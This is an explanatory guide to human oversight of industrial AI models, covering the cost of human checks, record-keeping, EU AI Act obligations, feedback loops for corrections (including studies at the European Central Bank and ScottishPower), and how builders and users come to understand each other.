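The upper and lower limits depend on costs. In this invented example, stopping a production line costs €4,000 and prevents the failure, while an unprevented failure costs €60,000. The risk is 10%, so 10 of every 100 such alarms are real faults. An engineer can examine the line first for €500, and the plant then stops the line only if the engineer flags it.

| Choice | Cost of 100 alarms | Average per alarm |
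|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 100 stops: €400,000 | €4,000 |
| Keep running | 10 failures: €600,000 | €6,000 |
| Check that catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound cases | 100 checks: €50,000; 27 stops: €108,000; 1 failure: €60,000 | €2,180 |
| Check that flags 55% of both kinds | 100 checks: €50,000; 55 stops: €220,000; 4.5 failures: €270,000 | €5,400 |

The general formula for the average cost of checking first is

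$$C=c+S\,\bigl[pd+(1-p)f\bigr]+F\,p(1-d)$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $S$ the cost of a stop and $F$ the cost of a failure. The risk is $p$, and the check flags a share $d$ of real faults and a share $f$ of sound cases.

With the better check, the average cost is €1,300 plus €88 for each percentage point of risk. The rule's lower limit is about 2.5%, below which running without a check is cheaper, and its upper limit is about 31%, above which stopping at once is cheaper. If the pump with the 30% risk had the same costs, a check would save only €60 compared with stopping at once, so a busy operator might as well stop it.

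Waiting for a planned stop can save money. Suppose the line has one on Saturday, when the repair would add only €1,000, and three of the ten faults would cause a failure before then. Waiting until Saturday costs an average of €2,770 per alarm, which is less than stopping tonight but more than using the better check.

The check that flags 55% of both kinds is no better than chance. A flagged line still has a 10% risk of failure, so the plant pays €500 for a check that in effect picks which lines to stop at random. Although an expert nominally reviews every alarm, the plant would save €1,400 per alarm by skipping the review and stopping every line.

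Managers should therefore test how accurate a human check is before relying on it as a safeguard. They can do this by replaying old alarms to engineers, as in a trial of explanations. If the engineers find 45 of 50 real faults, their true detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. Even at 79%, the average cost would be about €2,800, provided they still flag only 20% of sound cases. At that rate of false flags, they would have to catch at least 58% of faults for the check to cost less on average than stopping at once. The replay should use faults that the model raised alarms about, since engineers may be better or worse at recognising those than faults in general.

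The calculation also assumes that the model's 10% estimate is right. If only 4 in 100 such alarms were real faults, running without a check would cost €2,400 on average, and stopping at once would fall from second-best choice to worst. The better check would still be cheapest, at about €1,650. These figures cover only money, so where a failure could injure someone, the plant needs a fixed safety limit, because comparing average costs could justify leaving a dangerous machine running.

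### What to record

A second person should be able to repeat the judgement later from the record alone.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pump model 4.2, trained on 3 March |
| Readings as the model received them | Saved file for 02:05, with filled-in values marked |
| Reference data | 400 healthy pumps of this type, January to June |
| Explanation settings | SHAP, average of 25 runs, seeds and software version saved |
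| What the operator saw | Risk 30%; vibration first, temperature second; no warnings |
| Decision and reason | Stopped at 02:14; casing hot and bearing noisy |
| Outcome | Technician opened the pump; bearing worn |

The operator should write down the reason for the decision before anyone knows the outcome, because people easily remember a lucky guess as sound judgement. One sentence about what the operator saw is enough. A long form would probably stay empty until the end of the shift, when the operator may have forgotten the details.

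If the operator stops a pump and it doesn't fail, the stop may have prevented a failure or been unnecessary, so a technician should inspect the part and record its condition. If the operator leaves the pump running, somebody should record whether it fails within the period the prediction covers. The plant needs both records to estimate how many real faults its engineers catch and how many sound pumps they flag.

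### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will legally require oversight and record-keeping for some uses. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its strictest general rules to systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who supplies the system, from the deployer, who uses it. A factory that buys a pump model is a deployer, and one that builds its own may be both. The two most relevant provisions are *Article 14* and *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online.

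Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Explanations can help people interpret the output. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", but it doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method.

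Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A pump bearing can take longer than that to wear out, so a plant that wants to learn from its decisions should keep its records longer. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

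These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

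The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to help high-risk systems comply, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But public authorities must make their older high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030.

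### Which industrial uses count as high-risk

Most of the factory models described so far would probably not be high-risk. This depends largely on whether the system is a safety component, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or convenience, such as software that detects scratches on a washing-machine door. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if the company calls it quality control.

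The Commission gives examples in *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*, two pages of its guidance on the Act.

| Use | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensing in the drinking-water supply | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Operators use it for critical functions |
| Warning a grid control centre of a possible outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
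| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Checking photographs of newly installed electricity meters | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Deciding who receives an essential public benefit | Yes | It can affect a person's livelihood and rights |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since a warning of an outage also supports a decision about stability. The Commission's test seems to be whether the grid could run safely without the system. Companies should treat its answers as provisional. The infrastructure examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

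A model used only to predict when a pump needs servicing is probably not high-risk. If the factory connected the same model to an emergency shutdown that protects workers, the model would become a safety component, and its legal treatment would depend on the equipment and the sector.

The July amendment removed machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must carry over the relevant requirements from the part of the Act that contains Article 14, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory that uses AI as a safety component in a machine may therefore have fewer duties as a deployer than a water company would.

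### When the human in the loop is only a label

Companies often answer worries about a model by promising a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase suggests safety without showing what the human does or whether that helps. The paper compares this with greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

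A nominal reviewer can even reduce a company's obligations. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a decision with any human involvement may fall outside them. Similarly, one anomaly detector in the Commission's grid examples is outside the high-risk class partly because an operator checks its findings, but the example gives no evidence of how often the operator notices a mistake.

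Wilson and colleagues also object to the loop as a metaphor. A person controlling a remote machine receives sensor readings and sends back instructions, which makes a real loop. Wilson and colleagues say a decision system has no such return path. This fairly describes a loan application but not a control room, where stopping a pump changes the next vibration reading.

Their stronger argument cites Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with a model did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They suggest that improving a model may therefore make outcomes worse. This conclusion goes too far, because people still did better with a model than without one. A person using a good model can do worse than the model alone and still do better than they would with a poor model. But the finding does show that adding a person to a model doesn't always improve results.

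The best reply to these criticisms is that they apply to oversight that nobody has designed or tested. Wilson and colleagues themselves accept that people and machines can complement each other if designers take care in combining and evaluating the results. In the cost example, the better check saves €1,820 per alarm compared with stopping at once, and €3,820 compared with continuing to run. An operator may also know something that no sensor recorded, such as a burning smell or a repair finished an hour ago. Where Article 26 applies, a reviewer without training, authority or support would not satisfy it.

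This reply works only for a company that has measured how well its check works, and the law may not require this. Neither article sets a minimum share of the model's errors that a reviewer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn operators about overreliance, but a tired operator will still have only ten seconds to judge each alarm. A plant could train its engineers, name them in a procedure and keep every log, and still use the check that flags 55% of everything.

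## Returning corrections to the people who build the model

A plant that records its decisions and their outcomes will find cases in which the model or the explanation was wrong. To benefit from these records, it needs a feedback loop, a standing arrangement that takes users' corrections to the model builders and brings the resulting changes back to the users. The hardest step is usually working out what went wrong before any change is made.

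### Following one correction

Suppose an alarm puts a pump's risk of failure at 30% and the explanation ranks temperature as the top factor. The operator finds the casing cool, calls the process engineer, and leaves the pump running with the engineer's agreement. The operator then reports the alarm as doubtful and adds the note "casing cool". The software attaches the saved readings, the model version and the explanation to the report.

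The next morning, the process engineer finds that a technician replaced the temperature sensor two days earlier. The new sensor sends its readings in Fahrenheit, but the plant's data system treats them as Celsius, so a casing at 45°C appears to be at 113°C. The fault is in the data, since the model's output was reasonable for a reading of 113°C and the explanation correctly showed that the model had relied on temperature.

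If the builder had made the obvious repair of labelling the alarm as false and retraining the model, the model could have learned that a reading of 113 is harmless. It might then have missed a pump that really was that hot.

The engineer responsible for the data feed corrects the conversion and marks two days of readings as unfit for training. The builder recalculates the alarm with the correct temperature, and the risk falls to 11%. The builder also recalculates the plant's saved test records, which should give the same results as before because the model hasn't changed. The operator then gets a short message saying that the report was right, the sensor was sending Fahrenheit, and two other pumps had the same problem.

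Other faults need different people and different tests.

| What is wrong | Who may change it | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The label, such as "bearing worn" | The process engineer, using the inspection or repair record | The retrained model, on cases it has not seen |
| The data | The engineer responsible for the sensor or data feed | The reported case and every other case that used the same feed |
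| The model | The model builder, with somebody else approving the release | Accuracy, faithfulness and the written expectations |
| The explanation | The model builder | Repeated runs and faithfulness, while predictions should stay the same |

Operators should be able to report any problem but not edit labels, because they can see the alarm and the outside of the pump but not the bearing. The model's builders shouldn't edit labels on their own either, since relabelling the model's mistakes is an easy way to raise its accuracy score. Sometimes an operator reports a problem only because they expected the wrong thing, and they should still be told why.

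### Seven million securities

*Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger loop run by the European Central Bank (ECB). The Centralised Securities Database covers about 7 million live securities, such as bonds, shares and investment funds, and about 49 million that have matured or otherwise ended. The records come from commercial data providers, national central banks and other sources, which can disagree about basic facts such as a bond's issue date.

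Data quality managers at the national central banks look after these records. Fixed rules raise warnings, called exceptions, about values that look wrong. A manager can confirm or correct each of these values in an interactive tool. A separate bulk tool lets managers change many records at once, whether or not a rule has raised an exception.

Both tools log the value before and after each change. The researchers extracted over 1 million logged changes, covering 25 types of exception, and trained models to predict which records a manager would change. These logs are attractive training data because the experts produce them by doing their normal work.

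The managers can't review everything the model suspects, so the researchers ranked the records by

$$R_p=f(x_p)\times AO_p$$

where $f(x_p)$ is the predicted probability that record $p$ needs correcting and $AO_p$ is the economic size of the security, meaning the amount outstanding or the market value. A €2 billion bond with a 5% chance of an error scores 100 million, and a €50 million bond with a 90% chance scores 45 million. The manager therefore sees the large bond first, although its record is probably correct. That is reasonable if an error in a large security does more damage to the statistics.

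### What the log concealed

Most of the logged changes came from the bulk tool, but the researchers wanted the model to help managers in the interactive tool, so they tested it twice, once on all recent corrections and once on only those made interactively. Precision is the share of flagged records that managers had changed, and recall is the share of changed records that the model flagged.

| Type of record | Precision, all corrections | Recall, all corrections | Precision, interactive tool | Recall, interactive tool |
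|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue date | 0.963 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Maturity date | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |
| Coupon date | 0.063 | 0.305 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical classification | 0.735 | 0.996 | 0.249 | 0.365 |
| Amount outstanding | 0.409 | 0.762 | 0.502 | 0.230 |
| Security status | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.455 | 0.746 |
| Dividend amount | 0.369 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.621 |

The issue-date model looked excellent when tested on all corrections, but it flagged nothing when tested on interactive corrections alone. A bulk edit can repair one systematic error in thousands of records, which gives the model thousands of similar examples, while an interactive correction may concern a single odd case. If nine in ten issue-date corrections came from bulk edits, a model could find 74% of the bulk corrections and none of the rest, and still have an overall recall of 0.667.

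The researchers had trained the model on the oldest records and tested it on the newest, which is good practice for a model that will be used on future data. That didn't reveal this problem, because bulk edits dominated the newer records too. Only the separate test revealed it, before the system went into full use. Other plants could record how each correction arrived and test the model separately on each group.

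Results for security status hardly changed and those for dividend amounts improved, so the failure wasn't general. Only seven of the 25 exception types appeared in the interactive test, and the paper doesn't give how many records each figure is based on, so some of the zeros may reflect only a few cases.

The ranking results are harder to interpret. For coupon dates, the ranking scored 0.969 out of 1 for placing records that needed correction near the top of the first ten, although the model had flagged none of them. The ranking can do this because it uses the model's probabilities even when they are too low to trigger a flag. For dividend amounts, the reverse happened, and the ranking scored zero even over the first 1,000 records. Multiplying the probabilities by economic size may have pushed the real errors down the list. Mougan and colleagues report no comparison with ranking by size alone,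 so it isn't clear how much the model contributed to the good rankings.

### Investigating an error that the model missed

People who use the statistics sometimes notice a wrong value that the model didn't flag. They tell a data quality manager, who passes the case to a team of data scientists and subject experts at the ECB. The team first confirms that the model missed the error. It then looks at similar cases in the training data, the features (inputs) that contributed to the output, and simple rules that describe how the model treats such records.

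Similar cases, contributing features and rules can each suggest a different repair. Suppose a bond has had the wrong issue date for years. Similar cases might show that managers had never corrected this kind of error, so the training labels treated it as normal. The contributing features might show that the model treated the date as more likely to be correct because it hadn't changed since the previous month, which would be true of any old error. A rule such as "if nothing has changed, do not flag" would show that the problem affects far more than one bond.

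Mougan and colleagues also propose giving managers counterfactuals, which are changes to the data that would remove the flag, with weights that discourage impossible suggestions, such as an issue date before the issuing company existed. A manager should still look up the correct value, because the suggested change may only replace the error with one that looks more ordinary. If the manager accepts the change without checking it, the log will also record the model's suggestion as an expert's correction.

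The paper sets out which explanations different users need and gives examples, but it doesn't test whether the explanations helped anyone. There is slightly more evidence from another ECB system, which collects data from banks for their supervisors. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) reports that experts studied patterns a model had found in this data and used them to write new quality checks, which the ECB put into use. Experts also followed up a few suspicious values with the banks concerned, and some turned out to be misreported. The results are useful, but the paper gives no counts and no comparison with experts working without the patterns.

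The developers tested the pattern-finding software by checking that it found relationships already covered by existing rules. They normally excluded these relationships so that experts wouldn't waste time on things they knew, but put them back for the test.

### Correcting the explanation itself

Correcting labels can't repair a model that gives the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose a model that inspects circuit boards correctly rejects a faulty board, but the heatmap highlights an inspection sticker instead of the missing component. The label "faulty" is right, so the inspector can correct only the explanation.

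Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a way to use this kind of feedback, called explanatory interactive learning. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The software trains a model on the labelled cases available.
2. It selects another case, often one about which the model is uncertain.
3. It shows a person the case, the model's prediction and an explanation, such as LIME's.
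4. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered. If both are right, the person does nothing.
5. For each marked part, the software makes several copies of the case in which only that part is different, and gives them all the same label.
6. It adds the copies to the training data, retrains the model and starts again.

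For the circuit board, the copies would show the same missing component with the sticker blanked out or replaced, and every copy would be labelled "faulty". The sticker then no longer helps the model predict the label.

Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a square to a corner of each picture, and its shade revealed the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding several raised it to about 85%.

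The gain is large, but the corrections did not come from human reviewers. The researchers knew where the squares were and altered every training picture, whereas an inspector would miss some stickers and correct perhaps a few hundred boards. The effect also depends on the type of model. In another test, where two rules fitted the labels equally well, corrections steered one type of model towards the chosen rule but had little effect on another.

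*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on a similar clothing dataset. Accuracy was 58.3% without corrections, 89.4% with the best method, and 89.1% when the pictures had no misleading squares. A method that rewarded the model for attending to the right areas, without penalising attention to the wrong ones, stayed at 58.2%. On real pictures of skin lesions, none of the six improved accuracy. The researchers had no version of those pictures without the misleading marks, so the test may have been unable to show a benefit.

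Their results also show that an explanation the builder has used in training is no longer an independent check. One method penalised the model whenever a gradient-based explanation marked the square. Afterwards, a score for attention to the square fell from 25% to 0% when measured with that explanation, but only from 58% to 27% when measured with LIME. A better test for the circuit board would be to cover the sticker on some new pictures and see whether the model's answers change.

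An expert can also mark something that matters as irrelevant. Engineers at Hitachi ABB, for example, had not suspected the etching processes. If they had been able to correct the explanation at the start, they might have trained the model to ignore those processes. A correction to an explanation therefore needs evidence, just as a correction to a label does, and the builder should test both models on new cases to check that the corrected one predicts at least as well as the old one.

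*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys many other ways to use such feedback to train new models and repair existing ones.

### Software to carry the corrections

Most plants don't yet have software for any of this. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for such software, made for the EXPLAIN project, whose later guidebook described the power-plant and mining dashboards. ("MLOps" means the routine work of releasing and maintaining machine-learning models.) The design connects data management, training, release, user feedback and monitoring, and it treats the explainer as a component that needs its own version numbers and maintenance.

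Under its requirements, the software must record which explainer was used with which model and keep the explanations for later review. An engineer who receives a complaint about last month's alarm could then see what the operator saw. Users must be able to comment on predictions, data quality and explanations. The software should also monitor the explainer, for instance by checking whether small changes in the input alter the explanation.

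When the paper appeared, the project had built only parts of the design. The feedback component was a prototype that did not yet accept feedback on explanations. The design is useful as a checklist, but the paper contains no evidence that such a system improves models.

The design can also start retraining automatically when performance drops, which is risky if nobody has found the cause. Faubel and Schmid (2024), in *MLOps*, interviewed staff at three large European industrial companies in 2022 and 2023, and found automated retraining still at an early stage. One interviewee pointed out that a model may no longer fit because an operator has physically changed something in the plant. Plants also age, and then "you never know if it's really a problem of the model itself". If a valve is sticking, retraining could teach the model that a sticking valve is normal. An automatic trigger should probably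 open an investigation and let a person decide whether to retrain.

Faubel and Schmid also found that the companies commonly monitored their models but less often had explanations. They concluded that users need to be able to report an inadequate explanation.

### Keeping a log of what happened to each correction

A builder who receives many reports may fix some, reject others and forget the rest. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple document to prevent this. It starts with a description of the data, the model and its current results. Each record then lists who gave feedback and why, what the builders had shown them, what they said, which changes the builders considered, and how each change affected the results. A final summary describes the model after all the changes.

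A complaint may lead to new training data or to changes outside the model, such as a clearer screen, a monitoring procedure or a warning about where not to use the system. Builders should also record their reasons when they decide to do nothing, because a user whose report they rejected will most want to know them.

Barker and colleagues recommend testing changes one at a time where possible. Their worked example uses real figures but an invented regulator, which requires an image model to recognise more than 50% of a set of difficult vehicle pictures. The model recognised 34%. No single change raised this to 50%, but a larger network combined with a method of mixing training pictures reached 55%. That result may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the combination by its results on the same pictures, and the log has no record of a separate set for a final test.

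Barker and colleagues also interviewed three practitioners. All three expected one person to own each log and ask colleagues for their parts, and two worried that chasing those colleagues would be a nuisance. They suggest letting as many people as possible inside the company read the log and as few as possible edit it. That seems right for a plant too, since operators could then see what happened to their reports without being able to change the record.

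### A team between the builders and the users

Operators rarely have time to discuss a model with its builders, and the builders may not understand the operators' work. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, call the people who work between the two groups "bridges". At ScottishPower Renewables, the monitoring and analysis team filled this role. The model used about 1,400 inputs to predict when a turbine's brake pad would fail. A false alarm could send technicians up a turbine unnecessarily, which is expensive and can be dangerous.

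The monitoring team was to review each warning and write a summary for the operations team, giving a reason such as a rise in brake caliper temperature. The operations team would decide what to do and, if the risk was significant, tell the wind farm's staff.

The monitoring team also tried the explanations before other users saw them. The researchers were developing five screens, including SHAP values for one prediction, similar past cases, and a comparison of one turbine at different times. They added the similar cases at their collaborators' request. The collaborators also wanted to know whether an input generally raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the researchers added a measure that keeps the sign of each input's effect. To make such changes faster, they rebuilt the screens with simpler software that didn't require a specialist.

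This is a good way to collect comments about the screens. The paper describes in detail how a warning travels from the model to the wind farm, but not how the technicians' findings would travel back. Those findings matter most for correcting the model, because only the technicians see the brake pad.

The company planned to collect one to three months of data after introducing the screens and compare it with similar past periods, but the paper appeared before there were any results. Only about one brake pad failed per month across all the turbines, so counting failures would have shown little. The researchers preferred to track the share of warnings that the operations team investigated further. That share is easy to measure but could rise simply because the explanations were more persuasive. The share of investigations that found a worn pad would be a better test, although it would take longer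 to collect.

### How giving feedback affects the people who give it

Asking people for corrections can change their opinion of the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments on this. In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures in which software had supposedly detected faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected it by deleting or drawing boxes. The researchers told half of them that the system was learning from their answers, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

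In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, people who drew boxes thought the system had changed for the worse compared with people who only answered yes or no. The difference in their estimates of its accuracy fell just short of statistical significance, and their trust did not differ significantly. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that correcting the system lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. An earlier study by the same researchers found lower trust, but the new experiment reuses some of its participants, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

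The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had counted most. Some participants changed the list of words, but this had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Everyone's estimates of accuracy tended to rise over the three rounds, although the system again stayed the same. In the face task, estimates had fallen.

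The researchers suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the system's faults, while choosing important words feels more like teaching it one's own way of thinking. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as only the text task coming with an explanation. The participants were online workers and students who had to give feedback on every case, so operators who report only what bothers them may react differently.

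Participants were poor judges of whether the system was improving. Those who were told the face detector was learning gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly, although it hadn't used any. Operators' impressions are therefore weak evidence that a feedback loop works. The message that closes a report should include a measured result, such as "false alarms on these pumps fell from 12 to 5 last month".

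### When users correct only what the model shows them

A feedback loop can make a model look better than it is. If users see only the cases the model flags, they can correct its false alarms but not the faults it misses. The missed faults stay in the records as normal cases, and the next model learns from them.

Suppose a database has 10,000 records, of which 200 are wrong. The model flags 150, and the reviewers find that 100 of those are wrong. The log now contains 100 errors, all of which the model flagged, so the model's recall appears to be 100%. Its true recall is 50%, because the other 100 errors are among the 9,850 records that nobody opened.

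The ECB's ranking could have a similar effect. Small securities rarely reach the top of the list, so managers may seldom correct them, and later models would have few examples of errors in small securities. The paper doesn't measure this. The ECB has some protection because people who use the statistics can report errors the model never flagged.

Faubel and colleagues recommend guiding users first to the cases about which the model is least certain. This can make good use of an expert's time, but users would never be shown the cases where the model is confidently wrong. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) show in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* that a person who sees only the cases and explanations that the software selects can get a false picture of the model's quality. They call this narrative bias. They propose showing the person an explanation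 of the model's overall behaviour and letting that person choose which cases to examine. An experienced engineer may well find faults this way in cases that the software would never have selected, but engineers also tend to look where they already expect trouble.

The most reliable remedy is to review some cases at random. In the example, reviewers could check a random 500 of the 9,850 unflagged records. If they find five errors, the best estimate is that all the unflagged records contain about 99 errors, which puts the model's recall at about 50%. The true recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 76%, but this estimate is still far better than the 100% in the log.

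When errors are rare, reviewers must check many randomly chosen records to find any. If only one unflagged record in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain no errors about 60% of the time. Reviewers can instead sample a larger share of the records where errors are more likely, as long as every record keeps some chance of selection. For example, they might check 200 of the 350 records just below the flagging threshold and 300 of the other 9,500. Each record checked near the threshold then represents 1.75 records, and each of the others represents about 32. If reviewers found 40 errors near the threshold and one elsewhere, they would estimate 40 × 1.75 + 1 × 32, or about 102 missed errors.

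The log should mark each record as confirmed, corrected or unreviewed, so that the builder doesn't treat unreviewed records as correct. The builder should also keep some of the randomly chosen cases out of training, because testing the model on cases it has already learned from would overstate its accuracy.

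## Judging whether builders and users understand each other better

A correction log records what operators reported and what the builders changed, but not whether operators now understand the model better or whether the builders know more about pumps and the people who run them. A company that wants to find out should first decide exactly what it is comparing, because an operator's beliefs can become less accurate as they come to match the model's output.

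### The user, the model and reality

*How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2009) studies decision support systems (DSS), software that advises people on decisions. Its gap model compares the user's beliefs about what matters, the system's model, and how the world actually works.

Suppose an operator believes that temperature is the best sign of a failing pump and assumes the model relies on it too. In fact, the model relies mainly on vibration, and pumps fail when temperature and vibration rise together. The operator and the model are both wrong about the pump, and the operator is also wrong about the model. An accurate explanation can correct the operator's understanding of the model, but it improves their understanding of the pump only if the model is closer to the truth than they were.

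An earlier working paper by Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, describes an experiment with 72 business students who played the part of a charity's fundraising manager. Each student rated 20 past donors from 0 to 100. The student knew each donor's age and how recently, how often and how much that person had given. Software fitted a weighted sum to the ratings, which revealed how much weight the student put on each fact without having to ask. The distance between the student's weights and the true ones was

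$$d=\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j\,(\beta_j-b_j)^2}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the true weight of fact $j$, $b_j$ is the student's weight, and $\omega_j$ makes errors about important facts count more. The true weights were 20 for how recently people had given, 40 for how often, 10 for how much and 30 for age. If the $\omega_j$ are the same weights written as shares of 1, a student who put 25 on everything would have a distance of √125, or about 11.2.

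The students practised ten times. Some learned how much money the best possible ratings would raise, some learned which facts they were weighting too heavily or too lightly, some learned both, and some neither. Later they rated 20 new donors without help. The distance fell by 12.5 points among students who received both kinds of feedback, and by about 5.4 among those who received either kind alone. Students whose weights improved more were more willing to recommend the system.

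Testing people without the system was a good decision because it separates learning from copying. But the researchers had given the system the true weights, so any student who moved closer to the system also moved closer to the truth. This design suited their question of why managers undervalue good systems, though it can't show what happens when the system is wrong.

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, extended the model by separating customers, managers and developers, who need to understand different things. They also pointed out that a gap can be closed by changing either the user's understanding or the software, because the user may learn something from an explanation or the explanation may reveal a fault that the developers should repair. Their example is software that keeps advertisements off adult web pages. One explanation listed "welcome"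 among the words that marked a page as adult. This seemed odd until they realised that the classifier was right, because adult sites often greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age, and that it was the people who had something to learn.

They warn that changing a model to match a user's beliefs may take it further from reality, but don't examine this. They also don't address gaps between roles, such as the one between developers and managers.

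### Three organisations that tried to close the gaps

Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between builders and users directly in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, published in the *Australasian Journal of Information Systems*. They compared data scientists, domain experts, the model and reality in all six pairings, and followed three projects through interviews between 2019 and 2022.

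| Organisation and model | What builders learned | What users learned | Part that explanations played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state tax office: predicts who will fall behind on land tax | How the office collects the tax, and what a late payment means | Some debtors wrongly believed that they were still on a payment plan | Diagrams of each taxpayer's history showed where the misunderstanding arose |
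| Australian state hospital: predicts sepsis among patients waiting for emergency care | Nurses were too busy to make the rounds that the plan relied on | A fixed pulse limit misses many cases | Data scientists and the clinical director explained why the limits failed |
| US conglomerate: checks contractors' safety documents | Which of the model's assessments reviewers rejected | Their own reviews contained mistakes | The software highlighted the passages behind each result |

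Much of what the builders learned came from talking to people. For example, they could not have learned from any attribution that nurses were skipping their rounds, because an attribution covers only the model's inputs. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that explanations between people matter most early in a project, and that explanations from the software become more important once people use the model at work.

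The most convincing case of a user learning from a model comes from the conglomerate. In a blind test, an early version's output differed from the judgment of the compliance manager who had written the assessment criteria. She objected, a data scientist showed her the relevant wording, and she accepted that she had made a mistake. She could check the wording herself, so she didn't have to trust the model.

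The tax office's explanations are less reliable. Its data scientist said the team combined a neural network with a random forest and showed users which inputs mattered to the random forest. Users would therefore see reasons for only part of the prediction, and the neural network might have relied on different inputs.

The study can't establish how much anyone's understanding improved. The researchers interviewed 11 people, mostly project staff and managers, and none was a triage nurse. Nobody took a test before or after. The tax office started emailing people under 35 instead of sending them letters, and more of them paid on time, but the paper gives no figures or comparison group. The hospital had completed only a pilot.

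A more basic problem is that the three projects called expert opinion "ground truth" when they trained and tested their models. If reviewers learn from a model, change their standards and then judge the model by the new standards, the two will agree more often even if neither has become better at spotting dangerous contractors. A company needs to check both against an outcome that neither decides, such as later accidents or the condition of a pump when a technician opens it.

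### What CNH Industrial measured

CNH Industrial, which makes tractors, chose an indicator of how well people and software work together. It was a partner in XMANAI, a European project on explainable AI in manufacturing that ran from November 2020 to April 2024, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Black box AI*. At CNH, software looked for unusual sensor readings on a machine tool called the Heller 400 and used charts, including SHAP charts, to help maintenance workers find the faulty component.

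Perakis, Rodriguez and Lampathaki (2024) used simulated breakdowns for the evaluation in *An Explainable & Secure Artificial Intelligence platform for the manufacturing industry*. They report that the system and the workers shared a "high ratio" of relevant information while troubleshooting. They describe production managers' trust in the predictions as "medium", compared with a baseline of no AI at the plant.

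The indicator is sensible, since workers can't use information that never reaches them. But the paper gives no number for the ratio and doesn't report whether workers found faults faster, even though the project was started because of long stoppages. In the simulated breakdowns, half the workers could have diagnosed each fault with the system and half without it, while someone recorded the time taken and the number of working parts removed.

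### Why satisfaction and adoption are weak evidence

Satisfaction is easy to measure, but Honeycutt and colleagues found with their face detector that people can be fairly satisfied with a loop that does nothing. In the fundraising experiment, students thought better of the system as they came to share its weights. Those weights were correct, but operators might come to like a faulty model in the same way.

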